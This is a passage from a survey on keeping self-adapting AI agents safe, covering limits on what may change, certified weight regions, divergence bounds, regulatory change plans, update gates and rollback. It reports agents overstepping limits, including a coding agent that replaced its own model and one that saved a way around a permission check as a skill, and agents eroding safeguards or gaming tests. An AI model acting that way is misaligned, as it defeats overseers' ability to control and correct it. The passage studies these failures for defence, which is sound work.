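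A system can keep learning and still be Type I. The refund agent, for example, could spend years learning which of ten approved reply templates customers prefer. Writing its own lessons is Type III, because nobody can list the sentences it might write. The type also depends on the hazard. If the shop worried only about refunds above 200 dollars, every change the agent made would be Type 0, because the payment service enforces that limit separately.

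Diemert and Weber have tried their classification only on the water heater, and they acknowledge that other types may exist. ENTRUST's underwater vehicle seems to belong to another type. Its engineers set all 147 configurations before release, but the vehicle checks only while running whether they meet its requirements.

### Choosing which parts may change

The simplest way to limit change in a language-model agent is to specify which parts may change and freeze the rest. *Mimir* (2026), an agent that controls irrigation, turns repeated mistakes into short principles that it reads before later decisions. Its experience can't alter the language model's weights, the physical model of the field or the runtime safety limits.

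*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) arranges such permissions in five levels. Everything is fixed at the first level. An agent at the second level can adjust its parameters and memory, and one at the third can also choose among existing tools and strategies. At the fourth level the agent can also change its workflow, and at the fifth it can revise its own goals.

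An agent can drift at the second level even when its goal is frozen. The customer-service agent that collapsed after one well-rated refund never rewrote its goal; it only stored its past actions and ratings.

Permissions can also interact. Eslami and Yu point out that slow adjustment and infrequent switching may each be stable alone but unstable together. In the refund agent, the lesson about delays does less damage while the workflow requires a date check before every refund, but moving the refund ahead of the check removes that protection. A shop that approved changes to memory and workflow separately might never have tested them together.

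The most detailed design of this kind is for banks. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) proposes letting agents in a credit pipeline edit their instructions, their tool-call logic and the arrangement of their building blocks, while the weights stay fixed. He argues that a supervisor can review these changes because each is a visible edit with a cause, and that the bank can undo any of them by restoring the old version. A weight update doesn't divide into named changes in the same way.

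Akhtyamov simulated one step of the pipeline, which checks clients for matches with sanctions lists, bad press and political office. A client needs review if the type of match counts and the ownership stake is at least 25%. The program could change the threshold, add or remove one of five types of match, or swap the ownership check for another from a library of two. If thresholds run from 5% to 100% in steps of five points, the envelope contains at most

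$$2 \times 2^5 \times 20 = 1{,}280$$

versions. Engineers could examine all of them before release, as in a Type I adaptation.

Tight limits on what a system may change can exclude the right change. In one scenario, the supervisor decides that the 25% threshold applies to the effective stake. If someone owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the client, the original check uses the 40%, but the effective stake is only 24%. Changing the threshold can't make the check multiply the two stakes. When the program could edit only thresholds and match types, it proposed 1,890 changes and none passed the test. It succeeded once it could use the library, but only because Akhtyamov had put the correct check there.

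The envelope also contains very bad versions. Forty of the 1,280 versions count no type of match, so they flag nobody. When Akhtyamov replaced a careful test of each update with a weak one, the same program stayed within its permitted edits, but in 49 of 90 runs it missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. So if an envelope limits only which parts may change, individual updates still need to be tested.

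The simulation contained no language model. A real agent that edits its instructions could write almost anything, so the count of 1,280 would no longer apply. Fixing the weights would still make changes easier to read and undo, but it would do little to limit what the agent does. Akhtyamov also notes that the design doesn't protect a bank if its supplier updates the hosted model while the instructions stay the same.

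Agents must not be able to edit the envelope, even indirectly. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (2026) lets an agent choose changes from a fixed catalogue, while separate code defines what each entry does. If the refund agent could rewrite "template 4", a rule limiting it to ten approved templates would barely constrain it. Telling an agent not to change its weights isn't enough either if it has access to the files and the training tools. The coding agent that Irregular studied had access to both, and it replaced its own model during routine maintenance.

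### A certified region of weights

A company that retrains a system's weights can't check each change by reading it, but it may be able to calculate a region of weights in which every version is safe. Anisimov and colleagues calculate such a region for small game-playing agents with their method, SafeAdapt. An agent that has learned one task safely has to learn a second while staying safe in the first.

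Engineers start with a function $U(s,a)$ that equals 1 if action $a$ in state $s$ could lead directly to an unsafe state, and 0 otherwise. In Frozen Lake, a standard test game, the agent crosses a grid of ice, and the holes in the ice are the unsafe states. A program finds every state with at least one unsafe action and lists that state's safe actions.

SafeAdapt then looks for a box around the current weights. If $\theta_i^{0}$ is the current value of weight $i$, the box contains all weights for which

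$$\theta_i^{0} - \alpha_i \;\le\; \theta_i \;\le\; \theta_i^{0} + \alpha_i.$$

Each weight has its own $\alpha_i$. An optimiser makes the box as large as possible while ensuring that every version inside it chooses a safe action in every listed state.

The box contains infinitely many versions, so SafeAdapt checks them all at once with interval bound propagation. This method replaces each weight with its permitted range and calculates the range that each output must fall into. Suppose a state has a safe action that scores 2 and an unsafe one that scores 1, and each score equals its own weight. If both weights can move by up to 0.4, the safe action scores at least 1.6 and the unsafe one at most 1.4. The agent picks the action with the higher score, so every version in the box picks the safe action. If the weights could move by 0.6, the safe action could score as little as 1.4 and the unsafe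 one as much as 1.6, so the box would be too large.

In a deeper network, the calculated ranges become wider than the true ones. The method may then reject a safe box and certify a smaller one.

A state with several safe actions needs a stricter condition. The agent gives each action a probability, and if $m$ actions are safe, their total must exceed $m/(m+1)$. With two safe actions, the total must exceed two thirds. The likelier of the two then has a probability above one third, and the unsafe actions have less than one third between them. With a lower total, an unsafe action could still be the most likely. For example, safe actions with probabilities of 38% and 23% add up to 61%, which leaves room for an unsafe action with 39%. SafeAdapt finds the strictest threshold among the listed states and applies it to all of them.

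Training on the second task can use any method that adjusts weights step by step. After each step, a program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge. If a weight may lie between 1.6 and 2.4 and training pushes it to 1.5, the program sets it to 1.6. The box stays centred on the original weights, so no number of updates can take the agent outside it. Limiting only the size of each update wouldn't guarantee this, because small changes can add up.

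The theorem guarantees that after every update the agent still chooses a safe action in every listed state of the first task. It requires a finite set of states and actions, at least one safe action in every dangerous state, an original agent that passes the check, and an agent that always takes its most probable action. The second condition rules out situations like the car two feet from a wall. The theorem doesn't cover new hazards in the second task or guarantee that the agent will do either task well.

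Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake and on Poisoned Apple, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. They compared it with ordinary retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the first task but doesn't forbid them. The table shows averages over ten runs. A "dangerous state" is one with at least one unsafe action.

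| Game and method | Dangerous states handled safely | Safe attempts at first task | Score on first task | Score on second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before retraining | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, before retraining | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
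| Poisoned Apple, ordinary retraining | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, ordinary retraining made the agent unsafe in only 12% of dangerous states, but 90% of its attempts at the first task then ended in a hole. SafeAdapt prevented this and still learned the second task perfectly. On larger grids, up to 8×8, it stayed safe and lost only a little performance on the second task.

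The Poisoned Apple results show that SafeAdapt's guarantee covers safety but not performance on the first task. The agent never ate a poisoned apple, but it forgot much of that task, and its score fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with ordinary retraining. An agent can therefore drift from its goal without breaking any safety rule or exceeding the limits on what it may change.

SafeAdapt can't yet certify a language-model agent. The smaller Frozen Lake grid has 16 squares, whereas the refund agent's state includes everything the customer has written and everything in the agent's memory. Nobody can list those states, and a function that labelled every undeserved refund would already solve the shop's main problem. Language models also usually generate words partly at random, which the theorem doesn't allow. Anisimov and colleagues expect the certified region to become too conservative for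 larger networks.

A box around the weights also does not limit changes to memory. In the experiments on memory and saved skills, the agents became less safe even though their weights didn't change at all, so even the tightest box would not have prevented it.

### Limiting the distance from a reference

Engineers can avoid the problem of interpreting weights by comparing behaviour directly. They give two versions of an agent the same conversations and compare the probabilities of their replies. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P_i$ is the probability that the new version gives to reply $i$, and $Q_i$ the probability that the old one gives it, the divergence is

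$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

This number is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it into total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to any event, such as "the agent issues a refund". It lies between 0 and 1, and Pinsker's inequality limits it:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

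Suppose the shop accepts an update only if its KL divergence from the previous version, averaged over conversations, is at most 0.01. The total variation is then at most $\sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.071$, so a single update can't change the probability of any event by more than 7.1 percentage points.

Over several updates, the limits add up. After $n$ updates, the shop knows only that

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_n, \pi_0) \le 0.071\,n,$$

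where $\pi_0$ is the certified reference and $\pi_n$ the current version. After 14 updates the bound is 0.99, and after 15 it is about 1.06. Total variation can never exceed 1 anyway, so the bound no longer says anything. A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours would reach this point in about three days.

This doesn't prove that the agent has moved far, but small permitted updates can add up to a large change. If the agent issues bad refunds in 2% of conversations, a single update with a divergence of 0.01 can raise the rate to about 4.3%. A second can raise it to 7.4% and a third to 11.4%. Each update is permitted, but the second can take the rate past the shop's 5% limit.

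The shop can instead compare every new version with the certified reference. The total variation then stays below 0.071 however many updates there are. The guarantee for bad refunds is tighter. If the reference has a bad-refund rate of 2%, the rate for an agent within 0.01 of it can't exceed about 4.3%, which is under the shop's limit.

The limit also restricts improvement. If the reference handles 80% of late returns correctly, no permitted version can handle more than about 85.4% of them correctly, even if users' feedback would support much better performance. To let the agent learn more, the shop has to evaluate a better version fully and make it the new reference. The distances between successive references can add up, but each new reference requires a full evaluation. If the shop instead replaced the reference automatically whenever an update passed the ordinary test, changes could again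 add up without a full evaluation.

The effect of the 0.01 limit also depends on whether it applies to each token or to the whole reply. A language model writes a reply one token at a time, and the divergences of the tokens add up. If the shop allowed 0.01 per token, a reply of 200 tokens could have a divergence of 2. Pinsker's inequality would then only guarantee that the total variation is at most 1, which is always true.

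Even a small distance from the reference can hide a serious change, because the distance is an average. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a request for another customer's address. The reference reveals the address in 1% of these conversations, and the new version reveals it in 99%. The divergence in such a conversation is

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 4.5.$$

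If nothing else has changed, the average over all conversations is 0.0045, less than half of what the shop allows. With 50,000 conversations a month, the expected number of leaked addresses would rise from one every two months to about 50 a month. The shop's tests might miss the change, because a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no such request.

Engineers can control rare actions better by limiting the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. Anisimov and colleagues describe a method called SPoRt, which requires that the new policy never make any action more than $\alpha$ times as likely as a base policy does. With $\alpha = 1.1$, if the base policy has a 1% probability of revealing an address, the new policy could have a probability of at most 1.1%.

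But this guarantee weakens as a task gets longer, and Anisimov and colleagues note that it becomes empty over long ones. The probability of a whole sequence of actions is a product, so a sequence of $T$ steps can become up to $\alpha^T$ times as likely. If the base policy causes harm in 0.1% of tasks, this simple calculation allows

$$0.001 \times 1.1^{T},$$

which exceeds 1 at 73 steps. An agent that answers one question could keep a useful guarantee, but one that works on a software project for a day probably couldn't.

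### Changes that regulators allow in advance

Regulators have their own versions of the adaptation envelope. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), current since August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and their likely impact.

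The FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan for future changes together with the device. As Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, while some other changes still need one. For example, a company might plan to use scans from more hospitals to retrain a program that finds tumours, and to release each new version only if it still finds at least 90% of tumours.

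Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. This assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. But according to Recital 128, which explains the rule, changes that result from a system's continued learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Article 43(4) also requires the provider to describe these changes in the technical documentation.

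These rules don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk on either basis.

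It is still unclear how precisely a provider has to predict what a system will learn. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), by the European research centre CERRE, concludes that learning from users can qualify for the exception if the provider anticipated and assessed it and the changes stay within the limits of the risk assessment. At the time, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the guidelines include performance thresholds where possible, and lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications.

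Providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A broader one allows more learning later but requires more evidence at the start. Several of CERRE's examples are hard to classify even though they are much simpler than an agent rewriting itself. In one, a company periodically retrains a recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how well it works for different groups. In another, staff use a vendor-provided setting to lower the score that applicants need for the shortlist, which may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

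Akhtyamov argues that his credit design fits Article 43(4) because a bank could document every permitted edit, the library of checks and the test for accepting changes. This argument is plausible for the 1,280 versions in his simulation but much less convincing for an agent that writes its own instructions, since the documentation would describe how the agent changes but not what it changes into. No regulator has reviewed the design, and it lacks the bias monitoring that the Act requires of high-risk systems.

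An agent retrained like Composer would have a similar problem. Its developer could describe the training method and promise to release only versions that pass certain tests. But Cursor didn't predict that Composer would learn to make invalid tool calls or ask needless questions. A plan based on measured performance could cover such an agent only if the measurements detected changes that nobody foresaw. CERRE also lists new tools and revised system prompts among the changes that may affect compliance, and an open-ended agent might make both kinds of change every day.

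General-purpose agents pose a more basic difficulty because, as CERRE points out, they usually have no original conformity assessment for a particular purpose, and so no certified reference against which to judge a change. An office assistant with access to a company's systems might begin ranking job applicants even though nobody deployed it for that. The Act makes a company responsible as a provider if it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one, but this rule fits poorly when the agent's own behaviour creates the new purpose.

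If a change falls outside the envelope, the provider may not have to repeat every test. CERRE cites EU product guidance that exempts aspects the modification doesn't affect. For an adapting agent, those aspects would be hard to identify. Someone reviewing SE-Agent's new strategies for fixing bugs might reasonably have skipped the tests for harmful requests, and would have missed that the agent now refused far fewer of them.

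An approved change to one system can also disrupt another. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for complications afterwards. The second raises the alarm sooner for patients whom the first rated as high-risk. The maker of the first system then updates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. This changes which patients count as high-risk, so the second system may perform worse even though it hasn't been changed.

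Evidence that an agent stays acceptable over time is also scarce. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern and found 105 on behaviour but only 14 on whether results remain valid over time. The count measures how much attention each topic gets rather than the quality of the work, but it suggests that companies will find few established methods for supporting a plan. The paper also reports that the FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a draft. American banks have even less guidance to rely on, because the model risk guidance their regulators revised in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, as Akhtyamov notes.

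## Testing, accepting and undoing updates

An adaptation envelope can include bad updates, so engineers also have to test each update. An admission gate is a test that a proposed update must pass before it becomes part of the agent state. According to *PACE*, most self-evolving agents use a very simple gate, which accepts a new version if it scores higher than the old one on a small set of tasks.

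### From a proposed rule to a decision

A more careful gate also checks whether an update breaks cases the agent already handles correctly. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses the customer whose return label arrived late, then proposes the rule "when a customer mentions a delay, give the refund". A separate program replays the refused conversation with the new rule in memory, and this time the agent pays. The program then replays conversations that the agent handled correctly. In one of them, the agent rightly refused a customer who missed the deadline because of a delay in moving house. With the new rule, the agent pays this customer too, so the gate rejects the rule. If the program had no suitable conversations to replay, it could quarantine the rule, storing it where the agent can't use it until staff have reviewed it.

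Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this kind in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. Their software scores each turn of a session from 0 to 1 and notifies the agent if a score stalls or drops. The agent then writes a rule to fix the problem, and the software tests the rule by replaying up to three sessions with the same failure and up to two protected sessions in which something went well. The rule has to raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions, and no score in any replayed session may fall by 0.05 or more. The agent can't edit the scoring program, the gate or the saved sessions. But it uses the proposed rule in its live work during the trial, so a bad rule can cause harm before the gate rejects it.

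Over 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate accepted 1,244. Replay decided about 800 of the proposals and rejected 383. Of those, 172 didn't fix the failure that prompted them, and 211 fixed it but damaged protected behaviour. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted those 211 along with the 420 that passed, so a third of these accepted rules would have damaged protected behaviour.

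The true number of damaging rules could be lower than 211, because agents act partly at random and a score can fall by 0.05 by chance. The researchers didn't measure how often a repeated replay would give the same verdict. The number could also be higher, because a check on two protected sessions misses a lot of damage. If a rule damages 10% of the cases that the agent used to handle well, two randomly chosen cases will show no damage 81% of the time.

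When replay isn't possible, the software checks whether the failure comes back in the next three sessions. This weaker test has no protected cases. In the four runs on command-line tasks, which didn't allow replay, the gate never rejected a rule.

Agents with the software scored higher than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test the same rules without a gate, so the gains may come from the rules rather than the testing. The software also raised costs by 72% and made runs 1.7 to 7 times as long.

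Comparing results case by case reveals losses that an average hides. In *Learning to Compose* (2026), an update to a robot's program left its success rate on a basket task at five out of ten. The robot had learned to handle two new situations and forgotten two old ones. The gate allowed only one loss per task, so it rejected the update. *SAGE* (2026) also compares results case by case and penalises losses more heavily than it rewards gains.

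### When approved rules pile up

Even if every rule passes the gate, the agent can get worse as rules accumulate. In one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 168 tasks in simulated everyday apps. It scored 0.017 higher than the same agent without the software in the first quarter of the run, but 0.016 lower in the last quarter, by which time the number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70.

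The rules may have contradicted one another, or the agent may have paid less attention to each one as its input grew longer. The data don't show which. Another model stayed ahead throughout as it went from 10 rules to 47 on the same kind of task, so the decline isn't inevitable.

Tayebati and colleagues included a second check for this problem, which replays all the saved cases with all the active rules. It missed the decline for several possible reasons. It raises an alarm only if a single case drops by at least 0.05, and this loss was small and spread over many tasks. It also covers only cases that the software saved after a failure, and a replay may not reproduce how the agent searches through 70 rules during live work. Limiting the number of active rules would address the problem more directly, as would regularly testing the agent on new tasks with and without its whole collection of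 rules.

A gate can also let an agent discard its safeguards one at a time. Suppose the refund agent checks the delivery date and the payment service checks it again. Removing either check changes nothing in the replayed cases, because the other still catches every late return. The gate could accept the removal of one check as a harmless way to save time, leaving the shop with no backup if the other failed. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studies this loss of redundant safeguards. In one of its tests, an agent that asked its owner for confirmation failed one ordinary task for each owner who didn't reply, while a version without that step failed none. A gate that counted completed tasks would choose the version without the safeguard. To find out whether a safeguard matters, engineers have to test it with the overlapping ones switched off.

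### The two-gate rule

Passing a test on five sessions doesn't guarantee that a rule makes the agent better overall. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out what would guarantee overall improvement for agents that change their prompts, code and tools while the model's weights stay fixed.

Suppose every answer earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the agent's average reward over all its users' tasks. Let $Z$ be the share of answers that currently fail. An update can change $J$ in two ways. Its effect on the tasks that the agent fails is $L$, which equals $Z$ times the average gain on those tasks. Its effect on the tasks that the agent already handles well is harder to predict, so the theory limits only its size. Let $D$ be the average size of the change on those tasks, counting gains and losses alike. In the worst case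 all of these changes are losses, which gives

$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} \ \ge\ L - (1-Z)\,D.$$

Suppose the refund agent fails in 20% of conversations, and a new lesson raises the average reward in those conversations by 0.3. Then $L = 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. If the other conversations change by 0.05 on average, they can lower the overall average reward by at most $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$, so the agent improves by at least 0.02. If they change by 0.10, they could lower it by 0.08, and the lesson might make the agent worse.

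In practice the shop has to estimate these quantities from a sample. The two-gate rule accepts an update only if the estimate of $L$ is at least $\tau$ and the estimate of $D$ is at most $\delta$. The thresholds must also leave room for errors of up to $\varepsilon_L$, $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_Z$ in the estimates:

$$\Delta = \tau - \varepsilon_L - (1 - \hat{Z} + \varepsilon_Z)(\delta + \varepsilon_D) > 0.$$

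Under the main theorem, the probability that the gate accepts an update whose true gain is below $\Delta$ is at most $\beta$, which is the upper limit on the chance that an estimate is off by more than its stated error.

$\Delta$ depends heavily on the sampling errors. With $\tau = 0.06$, $\delta = 0.05$ and errors of 0.01, it is 0.0014, just above zero. With errors of 0.02, it is about −0.017, so the gate can't accept any update at these thresholds. The shop would need about 6,000 conversations to estimate a failure rate of 20% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

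The rule also stops working as the agent gets better, because there is less left to gain. Cai and colleagues show that it can't approve any update once the average reward reaches

$$1 - (1-Z)\,\delta - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the combined estimation error. For an agent that fails 5% of the time, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this ceiling is about 0.93. A better agent could still improve, but the gate couldn't confirm it. They propose an alternative rule that measures each update's actual losses instead of assuming the worst, which raises the ceiling at the price of more evidence.

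If every step meets the conditions, the guaranteed gains add up over a series of updates. But the shop has to collect new reference data after each accepted update, because the new version fails in different conversations. The theorem also covers only the average reward, so its guarantee can hold even when an update causes a rare but serious change. A limit on average distance from a reference has the same weakness.

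*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) uses the same name for a different, earlier rule, which requires a clear improvement on validation data and caps the new model's complexity.

### Two hundred updates at 1% each

A small risk per update becomes a large one over many updates. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of being harmful and still getting through the gate, independently of the others. Over 200 updates, the chance of accepting at least one harmful update is

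$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours would get there in about six weeks.

Many gates accept useless updates far more often than that, because they reuse a small set of test cases. *PACE* shows this with small models that revised their own instructions for solving maths problems. A simple gate compared their scores on the same 40 problems each time. When no real improvement was available, it accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% didn't help. The weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

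The paper's alternative is a betting test like those used to detect drift. It runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores any problem on which both succeed or both fail. The test starts with one dollar, which grows by half each time only the new version is right and shrinks by half each time only the old version is right. The gate accepts the update if the total reaches 20 dollars, which takes eight wins if there are no losses and more if there are. In the same experiment, this gate accepted almost no updates. But its 5% limit on the chance of accepting a useless update applies to each update separately, so it could accept an average of ten out of 200 useless updates.

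### A shrinking error budget

To limit the risk over an agent's whole life, engineers can set a total error budget $\delta$ and give each new test a smaller share of it. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe one schedule in which test number $k$ may wrongly accept an update with probability at most

$$\alpha_k = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The series $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots$ adds up to $\pi^2/6$, so the shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however many tests there are. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the errors' separate chances, so the total risk also stays within $\delta$, even if the updates depend on one another. Rejected updates use up their share too, and restarting the software must not reset the count.

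With a total budget of 5%, the betting test gets much stricter over time.

| Test number | Permitted error | Money needed to accept | Fewest wins in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | $33 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.030% | $3,290 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.0012% | $82,000 | 28 |
| 200 | 0.000076% | $1.3 million | 35 |

An update that wins nearly every comparison can still pass the 200th test easily, because the money grows by half with each win. The tests are most likely to miss small improvements. Wu and colleagues consider an update that wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%. With a permitted error of 5%, their test accepts it 28.7% of the time within 512 comparisons. By the tenth test, under a slightly more generous schedule than the one in the table, the permitted error is smaller and the test accepts the same update only 4.6% of the time. With that permitted error and 512 comparisons, even the best possible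 test would accept it less than 15% of the time.

The overall loss was smaller in the simulations of 40 rounds. In one setting, the shrinking budget accepted 5.03 useful updates per run, compared with 5.36 when every test had a fixed 5% limit, and it needed about 20% more comparisons. Across four settings, it reduced the share of runs that accepted any useless or harmful update from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. But almost all the errors it prevented were updates that had no effect. Even with the fixed limit, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful update.

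Having a proper test at all made a much bigger difference. In another simulation, a gate that used a quick check of eight cases accepted at least one harmful update in 76.5% of runs. Neither the fixed limit nor the shrinking budget accepted any in 2,000 runs, although the shrinking budget required about 8.9 times as many comparisons as the quick check. An online shop could reasonably use a fixed limit on each update, but the shrinking budget makes more sense where a single bad update could do lasting damage.

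In the long run, a shrinking budget can bring adaptation nearly to a halt. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test can supply only limited evidence, the expected number of accepted updates is finite, even over an endless series of proposals. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) finds a similar limit for gates that use imperfect signs to sort updates into safe and unsafe. A gate that proves each update safe avoids this limit, because it makes no errors and so uses no budget. The paper tested such a gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, accepting only changes within a certain distance of the original weights. The gate accepted 35% of the safe updates, but the proof relied on estimates of how strongly the model reacts to changes in its weights.

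### The supply of fresh cases

These guarantees also require new test cases. If the agent writes its next update after seeing the results of the last test, it may simply fit the update to those cases. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, calculate how large an improvement has to look before a gate can trust it. With one proposal in each of $T$ rounds and $m$ fresh cases per round, the measured gain must exceed

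$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(T/\delta)}{m}}.$$

With a total risk of 5% and 1,000 cases per test, this is 7.7 percentage points for a single update and 12.9 points for 200 updates. The shop could return it to 7.7 by using about 2,770 cases per test, but 200 tests would then need more than 550,000 fresh conversations. At 50,000 conversations a month, collecting them would take 11 months, and someone would have to judge whether the agent handled each one correctly.

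A second experiment by Wu and colleagues shows why the fresh cases are useful. They retrained an image classifier twice. The first update improved accuracy by 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 points on a separate confirmation set, so the gate accepted it. The second seemed to add another 0.43 points on the development images, but the gain did not appear on the confirmation set, so the gate kept the old version.

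Small permitted losses add up over many updates, just as small permitted changes do. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon called this "bio-creep" in a 2021 study of updates to medical software. The remedy is again to compare every version with the certified reference.

Agents that propose their own updates might find ones that exploit weaknesses in the test. For such agents, *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines paired tests with a shrinking budget, but acknowledges that nobody has proved the combination safe.

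### A gate that accepts nothing

A very cautious gate can end up avoiding harmful updates by rejecting every update. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Ma and Wu on a simulated robot that learns to push an object. The experiment tested two gates on the same series of updates. One used a conservative bound based on the range of possible scores and accepted none of the updates. The other counted only the trials in which the old and new versions had different results, and it accepted 31.6% of the updates when it had 2,000 trials per stage.

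An invented example shows how two sound methods can disagree so much. Suppose that in 2,000 trials the new version succeeds 60 times where the old one failed, and fails 30 times where the old one succeeded. The success rate has risen by 1.5 percentage points. A standard range-based bound with a 5% error limit allows for a sampling error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 20}{2000}} \approx 0.055,$$

or 5.5 points, so it can't rule out that the new version is worse. The paired test looks only at the 90 trials that differed. If the versions were equally good, the new one would win 60 or more of these about 0.1% of the time, so the gate accepts it.

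In separate runs, Ma and Wu found that the robot learned better when it always adopted the retrained version than with either gate. Luo and colleagues describe robot experiments with the opposite result. When an agent kept revising the software around a robot's controller, accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds. A gate that accepted a revision only if it beat the current version raised success on new tasks from 51% to 67%. An agent needs a strict gate when many proposals are bad, but the gate mainly delays progress when most are good. Ma and Wu's results come from calculations and a simple simulation in which a failed push did no damage, so they don't show that a real robot could safely do without a gate.

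### Rolling back and tracing a bad update

Any gate that accepts useful updates will sometimes accept a bad one, so the shop also needs a way to undo updates. The simplest way is rollback, which restores a saved earlier version. Rollback works well if the shop saves all parts of the agent's state together. If staff restore last month's tools but keep this month's memory, the agent may follow lessons about a tool it no longer has. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend restoring a compatible set of versions instead of a single file or checkpoint.

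Rollback can also remove many good updates. If the shop discovers after 100 updates that the 40th was bad, going back to version 39 also discards the 60 updates that came after it. Staff could put those 60 through the gate again, one by one, but some of them may depend on the bad one.

Deleting only the bad entry is less disruptive but may leave its effects in place. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check. The agent saves the trick as a skill and uses it in later tasks, and developers then train a new model on records of those tasks. Deleting the saved skill at that point changes neither the records nor the new model's weights.

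To find everything that came from a bad entry, the system has to record where each item came from. Suppose the bad lesson "when a customer mentions a delay, give the refund" influenced 30 conversations. The agent later drew a second lesson from 12 well-rated conversations, including three of those 30. With a complete record, a program can find the second lesson, remove the three conversations and check whether the other nine still support the lesson. Without one, the second lesson looks independent of the first. MemTX, a system that Gong and colleagues mention, keeps such records and separates writing something to memory from accepting it as true.

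Even a good record can't always show which memories influenced a new lesson, because a language model reads many of them before writing it. If the program treats them all as possible sources, it may have to recheck most of the memory after a single bad entry, but if it counts only those the model cites, it may miss others that influenced the lesson.

Showing that a repair worked is also much harder than showing that an attack did. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful route proves an attack is possible, but a repair has to cover every place where the bad influence could return. Their survey found little evidence on repairing derived entries, or on what happens when a repaired agent starts adapting again. A test right after the cleanup could miss a leftover skill that the agent retrieves only months later.

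### Retraining and other partial repairs

Developers may want to restore an agent's safe behaviour without losing what it has learned. Shao and colleagues tried this on one of their self-trained coding models. A short round of safety training raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training.

They also tried adding instructions to agents whose weights hadn't changed. They told the bug-fixing agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. In the automatically optimised workflow, they told the step that chooses among answers to pay attention to safety. The table shows how the agents responded to requests for harmful code, and how much of the change each instruction reversed.

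| Agent and measure | Before adapting | After adapting | After repair | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-fixing memory, refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Bug-fixing memory, harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% | 38% |
| Optimised workflow, refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| Optimised workflow, harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% | 20% |

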